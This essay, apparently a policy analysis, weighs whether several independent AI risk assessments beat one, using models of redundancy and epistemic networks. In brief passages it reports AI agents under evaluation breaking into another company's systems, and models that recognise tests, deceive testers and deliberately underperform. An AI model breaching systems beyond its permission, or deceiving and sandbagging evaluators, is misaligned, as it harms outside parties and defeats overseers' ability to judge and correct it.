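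A report can also influence the UN without any agreement. Their example is the Stern Review, a study of the economics of climate change that the British government commissioned and published in 2006. They say that the UN drew on it in its own work and that both gained credibility as a result. This is good evidence that an outside report can matter, but not evidence for coordination, since none was needed. It is also a single success, and a fair test would include national reviews that the UN ignored.

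Some of the looser links now exist. Bengio and colleagues note that the UN nominated one of the advisers to the 2026 Safety Report. Bengio also leads both bodies, though they do not appear to have a public memorandum between them.

### What governments built instead

The plan's main idea was that governments should be closely involved in one report and at a distance from the other. Governments did not follow the plan. The UN Panel's experts and the Safety Report's writers both control their own text, and both groups report every year. The Panel most resembles the radiation committee, the model that Pouget and colleagues thought would suit AI least.

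The Panel also writes about much of what the plan had left to the academics. It calls general-purpose AI the "main topic" of its preliminary report. In July 2026 its members said they might write thematic briefs on the environment, child safety, governance, space, the courts and financial markets, among other subjects. But the Panel's first brief, published on 21 September, was about an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The members released it unedited, in time for that week's gathering of world leaders. Pouget and colleagues had expected a UN process to be too slow for this kind of work.

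The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI differs from the Safety Report in its breadth and in how its members got their seats, but on the risks of advanced AI, the gap it fills was already much smaller than the UN's standard answer to the charge of duplication implies. The Panel's *FAQ* describes it as filling "a specific gap that no existing body currently addresses", and contrasts it with one-off reports and temporary initiatives. The *FAQ* does not mention the Safety Report, whose first full edition came out seven months before the General Assembly created the Panel.

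The UN report became yearly partly because diplomats wanted it to be. A draft resolution of March 2025 called for an annual report, and researchers at the Oxford initiative tried to fit government approval into that timetable. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) recommended a council of 40 states, elected by the General Assembly, to approve a report drafted by 15 to 20 experts with no current ties to government or industry. The council would aim for consensus but could approve the report, or change its wording, by a two-thirds majority. Four working groups, including one on AI's capabilities and risks, would report every six months.

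Robert Trager was also a core contributor to the 2024 paper. That group had treated government approval as slow and assigned yearly reporting to a separate body. Eight months later, in April 2025, Morse and colleagues thought that one UN panel could report yearly with government approval, provided that no single state could block it. They also suggested making the UK AI Security Institute vice-chair of the group on capabilities and risks, so that the UN's work and the Safety Report would fit together and could merge "if so desired".

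Nobody has tried this procedure on AI, and the General Assembly did not create a council that could use it. Its weakness is that, on a council of 40, 27 votes would be enough to approve a report over the objections of both the United States and China, the two governments that matter most because their companies develop almost all the leading models.

### Whether the argument survives

Pouget and colleagues justified having two bodies by giving them different jobs, but the most important difference no longer exists. The Safety Report and the UN Panel's report are both fast reports by independent experts, and there is no slower report that governments have approved. Having both therefore doesn't provide the buy-in that was supposed to come from writing a report with governments.

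The Panel's speed is also a problem for the argument, because it shows that the UN can publish quickly when states don't have to approve the text. This fits the 2024 claim that approval takes time, but it removes one of the main reasons for producing the fast report outside the UN. An advocate of a single assessment could add that the Panel is close to the "UN-led scientific report" that Pouget and colleagues called the most viable option if there could be only one. But they didn't say that one report would be as good as two, and two are evidently possible.

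The case for depth has held up better. Pouget and colleagues warned that a scientist-led UN process might dilute the content on AI risks. Given the subject of the first brief, that has not clearly happened so far, but the Panel's members still have seven domains to cover on a small budget. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) raises the same worry about the AI summits, and calls for two tracks of participation so that growing public engagement does not displace sustained work on frontier AI. Bengio, Trager, Morse and Lall are among its authors, so this is largely the same circle applying its view to a new case.

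A well-funded working group inside the UN Panel might provide depth without a second body, and Morse and colleagues had found a way to bring in British expertise. But a working group can't provide distance from the UN. It would be subject to the General Assembly's exclusion of military AI from the Panel's work, and to any changes the Assembly makes to the Panel's terms after September 2027. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) also argue, in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, that the Panel has yet to settle how it understands, secures and demonstrates its independence. A report hosted outside the UN could continue if states weakened the Panel, although the Safety Report has no permanent host and is hardly secure itself.

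Governments could still try to restore the division of labour. The Safety Report has already narrowed its scope to emerging risks, and the UN Panel could leave those to it and concentrate on health, languages, work and rights. The September brief suggests that this would be hard to keep up, because the experts on both will want to assess any serious incident. A UN panel on AI that said nothing about the Hugging Face breach would have looked irrelevant to the leaders meeting in New York, and the Safety Report can't easily leave out such an incident either.

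If the two assessments no longer divide the work, the reason for keeping both is that governments get a second opinion. That is a reasonable justification, but it changes the purpose of coordination. Two bodies that divide subjects between them should plan together and share staff, whereas a second opinion is worth more when the people giving it have worked separately. The same reasoning could justify a third assessment, since another group of experts could notice something that the first two had missed.

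## The case for many independent assessments

If a third group of experts could catch what two others had missed, so could a fourth or a tenth. Hardly anyone in the AI debate has explicitly argued for many assessments, but several groups distrust a single official account, for different reasons. Philosophers of science also argue, more generally, that a research community learns more when its members don't all take the same approach.

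### Distrust of official consensus

Shortly after the Bletchley summit, James Broughel, a senior fellow at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, attacked the idea of an IPCC for AI. His article, *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake*, also ran in Forbes. He wrote that critics accuse the IPCC of dwelling on risks, pressing scientists to conform and letting governments fill author teams with ideological allies. He also feared that an AI panel would move from summarising research to approving new models before release. In a press statement from the institute, *Ex Google CEO's Call for UN Organization Focused on Artificial Intelligence*, he said that international bodies push scientists towards "artificial consensuses".

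Conformity is a serious worry whether or not climate scientists are too gloomy. People who write a report together want to finish it and may have to work with one another afterwards, so a member with doubts may let a sentence pass. Readers can't tell whether the group agreed because of the evidence or because its members were tired. If five groups that had never met all reached the same finding, readers would have a better reason to believe it.

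Broughel repeats accusations against the IPCC without testing them, and other critics suspect the opposite bias. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, mostly admires the IPCC but notes that its search for consensus favours outcomes that scientists can quantify, which may lead it to play down extreme possibilities. Both groups of critics blame the pursuit of consensus. If they are right about that, a consensus report on AI could go wrong on the extreme risks, which matter most, because AI experts disagree most about them.

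Broughel's colleague Jessica Melugin gave a clearer idea of what the institute would prefer in an opinion piece for Fox News, where she argued more broadly for relying on the market instead of expert panels. She wrote that no small group can take in everything that engineers, users and entrepreneurs collectively know. Economists call this the knowledge problem, and it is a standard argument against central planning. She also doubted that China or the European Union would judge American companies impartially. Finally, she objected that politicians help write the IPCC's final reports, though they don't help write either of the main AI assessments.

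This is an argument for having no official assessment at all. Markets gather scattered knowledge, since a company that builds something nobody wants will lose money. But they give a company little reason to look for harms that fall on strangers, and a minister can't learn from prices whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. The knowledge problem is still a fair objection to any panel of 40 people, who will miss things that nurses, programmers and bank clerks have noticed. Adding assessors who encounter AI in different settings could address this objection, but Melugin did not propose that.

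### A process that researchers would run

Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher who helped write the first full Safety Report, thinks governments have good ways of collecting evidence about AI but no way of finding out what the field as a whole believes. He wants NeurIPS, the leading academic conference on AI, to do that.

Bommasani's argument depends on the difference between summarising evidence and forming a consensus. The Safety Report summarises evidence, and he calls it the best available work of its kind. It can record agreement that already exists, but it has no procedure for bringing researchers closer to agreement, and he thinks its writers already have too much to do. The AI summits can't form a consensus either, because politicians dominate them.

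NeurIPS already brings together many of the researchers an assessment would need. More than 16,000 people attended in 2024, and researchers submitted over 25,000 papers in 2025. Bommasani suggests several ways to try an assessment there on a small scale. A standing group could work on disputed questions throughout the year and present its conclusions at the conference. A special track could invite papers that survey researchers' views or try to explain conflicting results. The organisers could also hold public debates and poll the community before and after to find out how far people agree.

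The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them with "state of the art" methods, but researchers have not agreed which tests qualify. They also disagree about thresholds based on computing power, such as the one in President Biden's executive order on AI, which required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Some researchers consider computing power a workable sign of risk, others think it a poor one, and others would use it only alongside other measures.

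A poll of thousands of experts would show governments how opinion in the field is divided, which neither of the main reports can do. If 30 writers say that experts disagree about a test, a regulator doesn't know whether the field is evenly split or only a few people disagree with the rest. A second poll after the debate would show whether the arguments had changed anyone's mind.

Bommasani expects some researchers to object that policy is outside the conference's scope, and he replies that the conference already accepts papers on policy. He expects others to object that the field is too divided. He answers that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently, and that people who rank the risks differently can still agree that better measurements are needed.

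Industry influence is a harder problem. Bommasani concedes that AI companies supply much of the conference's money, many of its attendees and some of its leaders. He would handle this in much the same way as the organisers handle conflicts of interest in peer review. That seems optimistic, because a whole field can't step aside from its main funder the way a reviewer can when a friend submits a paper.

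Bommasani's plan would give researchers a body of their own alongside the official reports, and he would like only one such body. He thinks parallel work is usually useful in science, even when it repeats itself, but he makes an exception for consensus because separate efforts to find a collective view may produce several views.

### Evidence from outside the leading AI countries

In February 2026, research groups from Asia, Africa and Latin America launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI at India's AI summit. Three months later they announced their own report, the Global South AI Safety Report. Digital Futures Lab, the Indian research group that leads the work, says in its newsletter, *Issue #32* (2026), that the report will examine how people in these regions build and use AI, which harms follow and where existing safety rules fall short. The co-chairs, Kalika Bali and Vukosi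 Marivate, aim to publish the first edition before the Swiss AI summit in 2027.

The best argument for such a report comes from Liz Orembo, a researcher at Research ICT Africa. *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) separates model risks from deployment risks. Model risks come from what a system can do, such as deceiving its testers or helping with a cyberattack. Deployment risks depend on who uses the system and where. For example, a credit-scoring program may shut out street traders who have no payslips, or a welfare system may leave people no way to appeal. A model can pass every safety test in London and still do harm in Nairobi, because the tests assume working courts, a data protection authority and a press that exposes failures.

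Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) records more examples from speakers at the network's launch. Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation said when a pregnant woman's waters break, the phrase her family would use translates literally as "thrown away water", so an AI health service might miss an emergency. Chenai Chair, who directs an African language project, warned that a farming assistant with a male voice could provoke violence against women in some households. Her project works on 50 of Africa's more than 2,000 documented languages.

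Assessors in London or Montreal could include cases like these if someone sent them the evidence. But few people collect it, and those who do rarely decide what counts as a safety problem. Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, said at the launch that Kenya was the only country from the Global South in the international network of AI safety institutes. A regional report could change both the evidence available and the questions assessors ask.

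It is less clear that this requires a separate assessment. As Orembo acknowledges, the UN Panel's preliminary report reached a conclusion similar to hers, and the Panel itself publicised the medical mistranslations into Tigrinya. She asks mainly for new research, through a regional safety institute under the African Union, which would feed into international assessments. The Global Center on AI Governance, one of the network's founding partners, also wants experts to judge the evidence region by region, but its *Submission to the UN Call for Written Input* describes the UN Panel as well placed to lead this.

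Others want coordination among the separate efforts. *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) lists the forthcoming Global South report among several projects that the UN should help to connect. At the launch, Balaraman Ravindran, whose centre in Madras helped found the network, asked that such networks coordinate rather than compete as they multiply.

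The organisers also plan to turn their findings into "targeted global advocacy". A government that dislikes the findings could then dismiss the report as lobbying. The Safety Report and the UN Panel avoid making recommendations partly for this reason.

### Why a community gains from spreading its bets

None of these groups has shown that many assessments would be better than one. The philosopher Philip Kitcher made a more general case for variety in 1990, though he was writing about research rather than assessments. He began by observing that what is sensible for each scientist may be bad for science.

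Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten laboratories can each use one of two methods to work out the structure of a molecule. The better method has a 60% chance of success if all ten use it and 58% if only eight do. The weaker method has a 20% chance if two laboratories use it. If the methods succeed or fail independently, splitting the laboratories eight to two gives a 66% chance that at least one method works (1 − 0.42 × 0.80). Yet each laboratory, considering only which method is more promising, would choose the better one, and the community's chance of success would be 60%.

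Kitcher's solution relied on scientists' vanity. A scientist who wants fame may prefer the less crowded method, where fewer rivals are competing for the credit. According to the lecture notes *Network Models in Philosophy of Science* (2013), Kitcher held that fame-seekers may produce more successful science than people who care only about the truth.

### Zollman's model

Kitcher's laboratories differ in what they choose to work on. Kevin Zollman, a philosopher now at Carnegie Mellon University, asked whether it also matters how much researchers tell one another. In papers published in 2007 and 2010, he found that a group can sometimes do better if its members share less.

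*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains the simpler version of Zollman's model with doctors who must choose between two drugs. The doctors know that the old drug works 50% of the time. The new drug works either 50.1% or 49.9% of the time, but they don't know which. The true figure is 50.1%, so they ought to end up using the new drug.

1. Each doctor starts with a random degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that the new drug is better.
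2. Doctors whose belief is above 0.5 give the new drug to, say, 1,000 patients. The rest use the old one, which tells them nothing about the new one.
3. Each doctor sees her own results and those of the colleagues she is connected to, and updates her belief by Bayes' rule. Each success with the new drug multiplies the odds that it is better by 0.501/0.499, and each failure divides them by the same number.
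4. The doctors choose again. This continues until they have all gone back to the old drug or are all nearly certain that the new one is better.

Unlucky results can lead doctors to abandon the better drug. Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 55% chance that the new drug is better, which is odds of 1.22 to 1. A colleague then reports 470 successes and 530 failures with it. Even if the new drug is better, about one batch in 40 will be that poor. The 60 extra failures reduce her odds to 0.96 to 1, or a belief of 49%, and she returns to the old drug.

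If every doctor sees that batch of bad results, those with only mild confidence in the new drug may all stop using it at once. If nobody uses it, there are no new results to correct the mistake. But if the doctors form a ring, in which each sees only two neighbours' results, the batch reaches only two colleagues and the others keep testing the drug. Zollman found that fully connected groups agreed sooner but were more likely to agree on the worse drug. His 2010 version, in which the doctors consider every possible success rate instead of just two, gave the same ranking of the networks.

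The benefit comes from keeping both options under consideration for a while. Zollman found that stubborn doctors, who need a lot of evidence to change their minds, can do this even when they see all of each other's results. Stubborn doctors who also share little may never agree. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many methods of improving teamwork also work by keeping a variety of solutions under consideration until the group is ready to settle on one.

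Zollman's real-life example was research on stomach ulcers. In 1954 an American specialist, Eddy Palmer, examined 1,180 people and found no bacteria in their stomachs, but his method could not reliably detect the bacteria responsible. On the usual account, doctors abandoned the idea that bacteria cause ulcers because of his study, and it took 30 years for Robin Warren and Barry Marshall to prove that they do.

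The example now looks doubtful. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann searched the English-language research from the decade before Palmer's study and found that doctors had already largely dropped the bacterial theory (*Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, 2021). Earlier researchers had blamed the wrong bacteria, and others could not repeat their results. Meanwhile, treatments that reduced stomach acid seemed to work. Radomski and colleagues add that other historical cases of harm from too much sharing may be hard to find.

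### How narrow the result is

Rosenstock and colleagues ran the model again with many settings, at least 10,000 times for each. With ten doctors and batches of 1,000 patients, raising the new drug's success rate from 50.1% to 51% shrank the ring's advantage to less than 2%, and at 52.5% the advantage disappeared. The advantage also shrank as the group grew. With 100 doctors and the original success rate, the ring chose correctly 100% of the time and the fully connected group 99.12% of the time, but the ring needed 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the connected group.

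Sharing less helps only when the problem is hard, meaning that the options are nearly equal, the researchers are few and the data arrive in small batches. Otherwise it just slows everyone down. Rosenstock and colleagues found no setting of this model in which the ring was less accurate. But they pointed to a related model in which some participants are biased and try to persuade the others, and there the better-connected groups did better. That model is relevant to AI because companies have an interest in what assessors conclude.

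They also thought it odd to respond to a shortage of good data by hiding some of it. A community could instead demand more evidence before it accepts a theory, or encourage some members to keep testing a less popular one. Either would protect a neglected idea while letting everyone see all the results.

Zollman now accepts that the difficulty of the problem is critical. *Beliefs and Social Networks* (Zollman 2025) also cites laboratory experiments in which groups searching for good solutions sometimes did better when members knew less about one another's attempts. The benefit of sharing less information is therefore probably real but limited.

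Only some questions about AI are hard in this sense. A few hundred test sentences could show whether a translation program confuses antibiotics with insecticides, and keeping the assessors apart would gain nothing. It is much harder to settle whether an AI system that deceives its testers in a laboratory would also deceive people elsewhere, because the evidence is limited and open to several readings. If the model applies to AI at all, it supports using separate groups for hard questions like this one.

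### From experiments to panels

Isolation is useful to Zollman's doctors because they create the evidence they learn from, and when they stop using a drug, results about it stop coming in. This mechanism is largely missing for panels that assess AI, because they mostly read research that others have done. If a panel dismisses a good paper, next year's panel can still read it.

Kitcher's argument could still apply indirectly, through the effect of assessments on funders. If every official report called some line of safety research unpromising and funders stopped paying for it, the results that might have proved the reports wrong would never appear. Assessments that disagreed would give funders a reason to keep more than one line going. But funders also have their own advisers, and it is unclear how much notice they take of either main report.

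The information cascade, another model that Zollman reviews, may be a better match for panels. A bag contains mostly red or mostly blue marbles. People take turns to draw three in secret and then announce which colour they think is more common. You are fourth, and you draw two blue and one red, but the three people before you have all said "red". The first of them must have drawn at least two reds, so your draw and theirs together are level at best and perhaps 4–2 for red. The other two may have just followed the first, but their announcements give you no reason to prefer blue. So you say "red", and so does everyone after you, even if most of the marbles they draw are blue. Each person has reasoned correctly, but the group has lost most of its information. Groups in laboratory versions do waste information in this way, although people sometimes trust their own draw instead, which helps those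 after them.

Something similar could happen with reports on AI. If the Safety Report concludes in February that a risk is serious, the UN Panel's members may read it before they start drafting. Members who lean slightly the other way may reasonably defer to it. Governments would then see two reports in agreement and think the case stronger than it is. Eight more reports written in the same way would add very little.

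The comparison isn't exact, because people in the marble game announce only a colour, while panels publish their reasons and references. A later panel can look up the studies behind an earlier finding and reassess them, if it has time.

Zollman also describes models in which people repeatedly adjust their opinions towards those of their contacts. The best-connected people end up with the most influence, and two experiments with human subjects found the same. That is harmless or even useful if they are also the most reliable, but it makes their mistakes more harmful. Bengio, who already leads both main assessments, also sits on NeurIPS's advisory board, as Bommasani notes. A NeurIPS consensus would add thousands of new voices, but it would not be wholly separate from the existing reports.

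The strongest case for many assessments therefore depends on fairly strict conditions. The groups would need to read the original research and reach their own judgements before they looked at one another's conclusions. They could still share data, agree on dates and compare findings afterwards. But the closer coordination that Finlay and Ravindran want would have to exclude the findings, at least until each group had written down its own.

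## Whether a second assessment catches the errors of the first

Zollman's model is about how groups learn over time. A simpler reason to have two panels is that one may notice what the other has missed, but this works only if they tend to make different mistakes. Engineers face the same problem when they fit aircraft and power stations with backup parts, which they call redundancy. Giving two organisations the same job is also called redundancy, and many administrators regard it as waste.

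### Landau's defence of duplication

The American political scientist Martin Landau disagreed with those administrators. His 1969 article, *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*, opens with a flight on an airliner with a faulty rudder. The pilot landed safely and later explained that he had used other features of the aircraft to compensate. Landau concluded that airliners are reliable because they are so redundant.

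Landau thought reformers were building governments the opposite way, because they wanted each task to belong to one office and no two offices to overlap. An organisation like that works only if every part works. *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), an Acquisition Talk blog post on Landau's argument, calculates that a process with 100 steps, each of which succeeds 99% of the time, succeeds as a whole only 36.6% of the time.

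Landau took his solution from the mathematician John von Neumann, who had worked on how to build reliable computers from thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) describes the method von Neumann published in 1956. The designer feeds the same information to several identical machines and accepts the majority answer, so the system can be more reliable than any of its parts. Landau stressed that this need not cost much, because each added part multiplies the benefit. If a part fails one time in ten, two independent parts both fail one time in a hundred, and three all fail one time in a thousand.

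He also argued that an organisation with the fewest possible parts cannot detect its own errors, in a passage that Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) quotes. The blog's example of such an error is that the US Defense Department was paying over $400 million for an average rocket launch, and learned that a launch could cost under $100 million only when a second company, SpaceX, built its own rocket.

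This second argument applies especially well to scientific assessments, because their failures are harder to notice than a stopped engine. A report that overlooks a danger looks much like a report on a world without that danger, so governments may not find out until the harm occurs. If another panel describes the danger, governments at least have a reason to look again.

In *The Arrogance of Optimism*, Landau and Chisholm later called efficiency "the most pernicious doctrine" ever imposed on public administration. That goes too far for AI, where experts and money are limited and a second report on cyberattacks may take the place of a first report on something else.

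### Missed dangers and false alarms

*Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (Heimann, 1993) extends Landau's theory to cover both missed dangers and false alarms. It applies the result to NASA before and after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. NASA could mistakenly launch an unsafe shuttle or ground a safe one. If more offices have the power to stop a launch, the first mistake becomes less likely and the second more likely. If any one of several offices can approve a launch alone, the reverse is true.

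The same applies to warnings about AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a panel misses a real danger 20% of the time and raises a false alarm about a harmless system 10% of the time. Governments appoint a second panel with the same error rates. If the two panels' errors are independent, so that a mistake by one doesn't change the chance that the other makes it too, both miss a real danger in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases. Governments that act on a warning from either panel therefore miss 4% of real dangers instead of 20%.

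They will also act on more false alarms. The chance that neither panel raises one is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, so the false alarm rate rises from 10% to 19%. Cautious governments might instead wait until both panels give a warning. The false alarm rate then falls to 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, but these governments miss a danger if either panel misses it, so their chance of missing one rises from 20% with a single panel to 1 − (0.8 × 0.8) = 36%.

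Real panels read many of the same studies, so they tend to make the same errors. Statisticians measure this with a correlation, *r*, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the panels always make the same ones. If each panel has a 20% chance of missing a danger, the chance that both miss it is 0.04 + 0.16*r*. This is 12% at *r* = 0.5 and 20% at *r* = 1, the same as for a single panel. If each has a 10% chance of raising a false alarm, the chance that both do is 0.01 + 0.09*r*.

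| Arrangement | Real dangers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One panel | 20% | 10% |
| Two independent panels, act on either warning | 4% | 19% |
| Two independent panels, wait for both | 36% | 1% |
| Two panels with *r* = 0.5, act on either warning | 12% | 14.5% |
| Two panels with *r* = 0.5, wait for both | 28% | 5.5% |
| Three independent panels, act when two agree | 10.4% | 2.8% |

Whether a second panel is worth having depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose that governments ask about 1,000 possible dangers, of which 100 are real. If they act on a warning from either panel, a second independent panel catches 16 real dangers that the first missed but raises 81 more false alarms. That is worthwhile if missing a danger does more than about five times as much harm as a false alarm. It probably does when the danger is a new pathogen and the response is a few weeks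 of extra testing, but this is less clear when the response is to ban a useful product.

With a correlation of 0.5, the second panel prevents 8 missed dangers and adds about 40 false alarms, which is still about five false alarms for each miss prevented. In this example, correlation therefore doesn't stop a second panel from being worthwhile, but it halves the benefit to governments while the panel costs just as much to run.

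The last row of the table is von Neumann's majority vote. Three independent panels, with governments acting when any two agree, do better than one panel on both kinds of error, which two panels can't do under either rule. This is an argument for a third assessment, provided it is independent of the others. But panels don't usually give a plain yes or no, and nobody knows how often they are wrong.

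### How redundancy can backfire

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials quickly added guards at nuclear facilities, and experts urged Congress to add more. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards could make the facilities less secure.

One of his reasons was common-cause failure, in which a single fault defeats several safeguards at once. An extra guard, for example, might help thieves from the inside and knows how the other guards work. Downer gives examples from engineering, including the loss of Europe's new Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. Its guidance computer produced a number too large for it to handle and shut down. An identical backup took over, did the same calculation and also shut down, and the rocket broke up soon afterwards. Multiplying the two computers' failure rates would have made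 the chance of both failing look tiny.

Using different designs helps, but less than one might hope. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which programmers separately wrote 27 versions of the same program. In a million tests, the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. Some inputs were hard, and different programmers got them wrong. Panels on AI may have the same problem. The questions on which governments most need a second opinion, such as whether deception in a laboratory predicts deception elsewhere, are also the ones that two capable groups are most likely to both get wrong.

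Sagan also warned that people who share a duty may leave it to one another. A guard who knows that a colleague is watching the gate may watch it less carefully. There is no evidence that the experts on either AI panel have slackened in this way, but they have left subjects to each other. The 2026 Safety Report dropped four subjects: bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright. The UN Panel took up the first three, but its preliminary report mentions copyright only twice, once as something that investors need clarity about and once in a list of laws that may have to adapt. Governments don't get a second opinion on the other three subjects either, since only the UN Panel now covers them in any depth.

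Sagan's third concern was that people take more risks when they trust a backup. Downer describes a British Airways jumbo jet that lost all four engines in a cloud of volcanic ash in 1982. The aviation industry had thought a four-engine failure so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of one as instrument faults. If two AI panels agreed that some danger was remote, officials might similarly dismiss early signs of it. If the panels disagreed, someone would have to work out which one was wrong.

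### How independent the two AI assessments are

The UN Panel and the 2026 Safety Report involve mostly different people. Bengio and colleagues list 92 contributors to the report, but Bengio is the only one of its writers who also sits on the Panel. Three other Panel members gave advice or comments on it. The remaining 36 Panel members therefore have no earlier text of their own to defend.

Bengio matters more than a head count suggests, though. Because he leads both groups, he could easily carry a mistaken judgement from the first report to the second unintentionally, and colleagues who know less about advanced AI might hesitate to challenge him. But he is only one of the Panel's 40 members and shares the chair with Maria Ressa.

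The reference lists also connect the two assessments. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists the 2026 Safety Report twice in its references, under two different numbers, and the Safety Report's first Key Update once. At least 11 other entries are by people who helped write the Safety Report, including Bengio. Together, these entries make up less than 4% of the Panel's list. The two groups also drew on different research. The Safety Report's references include papers on hospital stockpiles and recovery from ransomware, while the Panel's include papers on AI toys and crop monitoring.

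But even a few shared sources can matter a great deal if important findings rest on them. The Panel's members cite the Safety Report or its Key Update in eight places, and in seven of them they cite nothing else. These include the statement that progress is continuing across the main areas of AI and the finding that existing rules for AI are fragmented and inadequate. The Panel also takes its account of the "evidence dilemma", and the phrase itself, from the Safety Report. The members don't dispute the Safety Report in any of the eight places, so on these points governments have one judgement repeated in two reports.

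The influence runs only from the Safety Report to the Panel, because the Safety Report came out a few days before the General Assembly appointed the Panel. It could run both ways from 2027, if the Safety Report starts citing the Panel. A claim could then gain authority each time one report repeated it from the other, without anyone checking it again.

### What they conclude about three risks

Both groups think AI could help people make biological weapons, but are unsure how much. In February, Bengio and colleagues reported that several companies had added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. In July, the Panel's members went further, writing that studies show AI "progressively lowering the expertise threshold" for making and using engineered pathogens, but that the extent of the danger is poorly understood.

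The Panel's members do not name the studies. Where they mention elsewhere that models might help private groups obtain biological weapons, their only source is the Safety Report's Key Update. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the members examined better evidence or described the same evidence more boldly. A government might still reasonably take the Panel's statement as confirmation from a second group, and even as a sign that the evidence has grown stronger.

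The Panel's members added more on cyberattacks because they could include events after the Safety Report. That report had described growing use of AI by criminals and state-linked groups, based on security analyses by AI companies. Since then, Anthropic's Mythos model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had begun using advanced models to find security bugs and fixed 423 in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025.

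Mozilla's figures are useful because they come from an organisation that had to repair the flaws, and not only from the company that built the model. But the Panel's members had this evidence because they wrote five months after the Safety Report. The Safety Report's team could have added it in an update, so we can learn little from this example about the value of having a second group.

The two groups also agree that safety tests are becoming less reliable, because some models can tell when someone is testing them. This agreement counts for more because the Panel's members cite original research on whether models recognise tests and can deliberately do badly on them. A reader can therefore check that the Panel's conclusion doesn't simply repeat the Safety Report's. In the same passage, though, the members rely on the Safety Report alone for the finding that governments mostly see the test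 results that developers choose to share.

That finding describes a source of error that both panels share and that changing their members cannot remove. If a company's tests miss a dangerous ability, both panels will probably miss it. The Safety Report's reference list marks AI company publications with an asterisk, which at least shows readers where the report relies on them, but the Panel's list has no such mark.

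The two assessments also share a source other than companies. All three of the Panel's charts on AI progress and spending use data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, and an Epoch researcher, Anson Ho, helped write the Safety Report. Epoch's data may well be excellent, but if it contained a systematic mistake, a second panel using it would be unlikely to notice.

Nobody can measure the correlation between the two groups' errors, since that would require a list of the errors. The correlation is probably well above zero for the risks of advanced AI, where the groups share a leader, several sources and a dependence on companies. It may be lower on employment, where the evidence comes from many economists and national statistics.

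A careful reviewer would catch some mistakes without a second panel. For example, the summary of the Panel's preliminary report says that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. The main text says roughly 60%, gives the earlier date as 1940 and specifies that the figure is for the United States.

The Safety Report had many reviewers, including 18 companies and about 30 civil society organisations. The Panel's members plan to consult outside experts more widely now that their preliminary report is out. Review is a form of redundancy that takes little effort, and it is probably the best way to find wrong dates and misread studies. It is less effective at finding what a report leaves out, because reviewers start from a draft in which someone else has already decided what matters.

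### Three readings of the same radiation data

Radiation scientists have much more experience of separate committees judging the same evidence. They measure doses in millisieverts (mSv), and a CT scan of the body gives a patient roughly 10. The most important evidence on cancer comes from survivors of the Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombings, whom researchers have followed since 1950. At high doses, the increase in cancer is clear. Below about 100 mSv, any extra cancers would be too few, compared with those people get anyway, for statistics alone to show how large the risk is or whether there is one.

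In 2006 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that the evidence on radiation and cancer fitted a straight line with no safe threshold. On this view, any dose adds some risk, and half the dose carries half the risk. The committee estimated that if 100 people each received 100 mSv, about one would develop cancer as a result, while about 42 would develop it from other causes. At 10 mSv each, the line implies about one extra cancer in 1,000 people.

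The French academies of sciences and of medicine had reached a different view in a joint report the year before. They doubted that the line held below 100 mSv, and doubted it even more below 10 mSv. They pointed out that cells repair damaged DNA or destroy themselves when the damage is too great, and argued that these defences work better at low doses. If so, the straight line overstates the danger of low doses. The academies still accepted it as a convenient tool for setting safety rules.

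The UN's radiation committee, UNSCEAR, took a position between the two. In 2000 it called an increase in risk proportional to dose the most defensible approximation for low doses, but it did not expect a strictly straight line in every case. In a later report, it advised against multiplying very small doses by very large populations to predict how many people would fall ill. If a million people each received 0.1 mSv, for example, the American estimate would imply ten extra cancers. UNSCEAR thought the evidence was too uncertain for that kind of prediction.

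The other assessments did not expose an error in the American report. All three committees knew about the bomb survivors and about DNA repair. The French gave more weight to the biology, while the Americans thought it was too weak to justify abandoning the line. Officials could see from the disagreement where the committees were relying on judgement rather than measurements. An official with only the American report would have known that the estimate was uncertain, but might not have guessed that two respected national academies would reject the method behind it. This is useful, but it isn't what Landau had in mind, because nobody could say which committee had made the error.

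The committees had also shared a mistake. To work out how dangerous a given dose was, they needed to know how much radiation each survivor had received, and for years they all relied on estimates from 1965. Around 1980, American physicists recalculated the radiation from the bombs and found that the old estimates greatly overstated the neutron radiation at Hiroshima. Another committee reading the same cancer statistics would almost certainly have repeated the mistake. The physicists found it because they went back to the source of the data. If a flawed test of an AI model misled both panels, someone would have to do the same.

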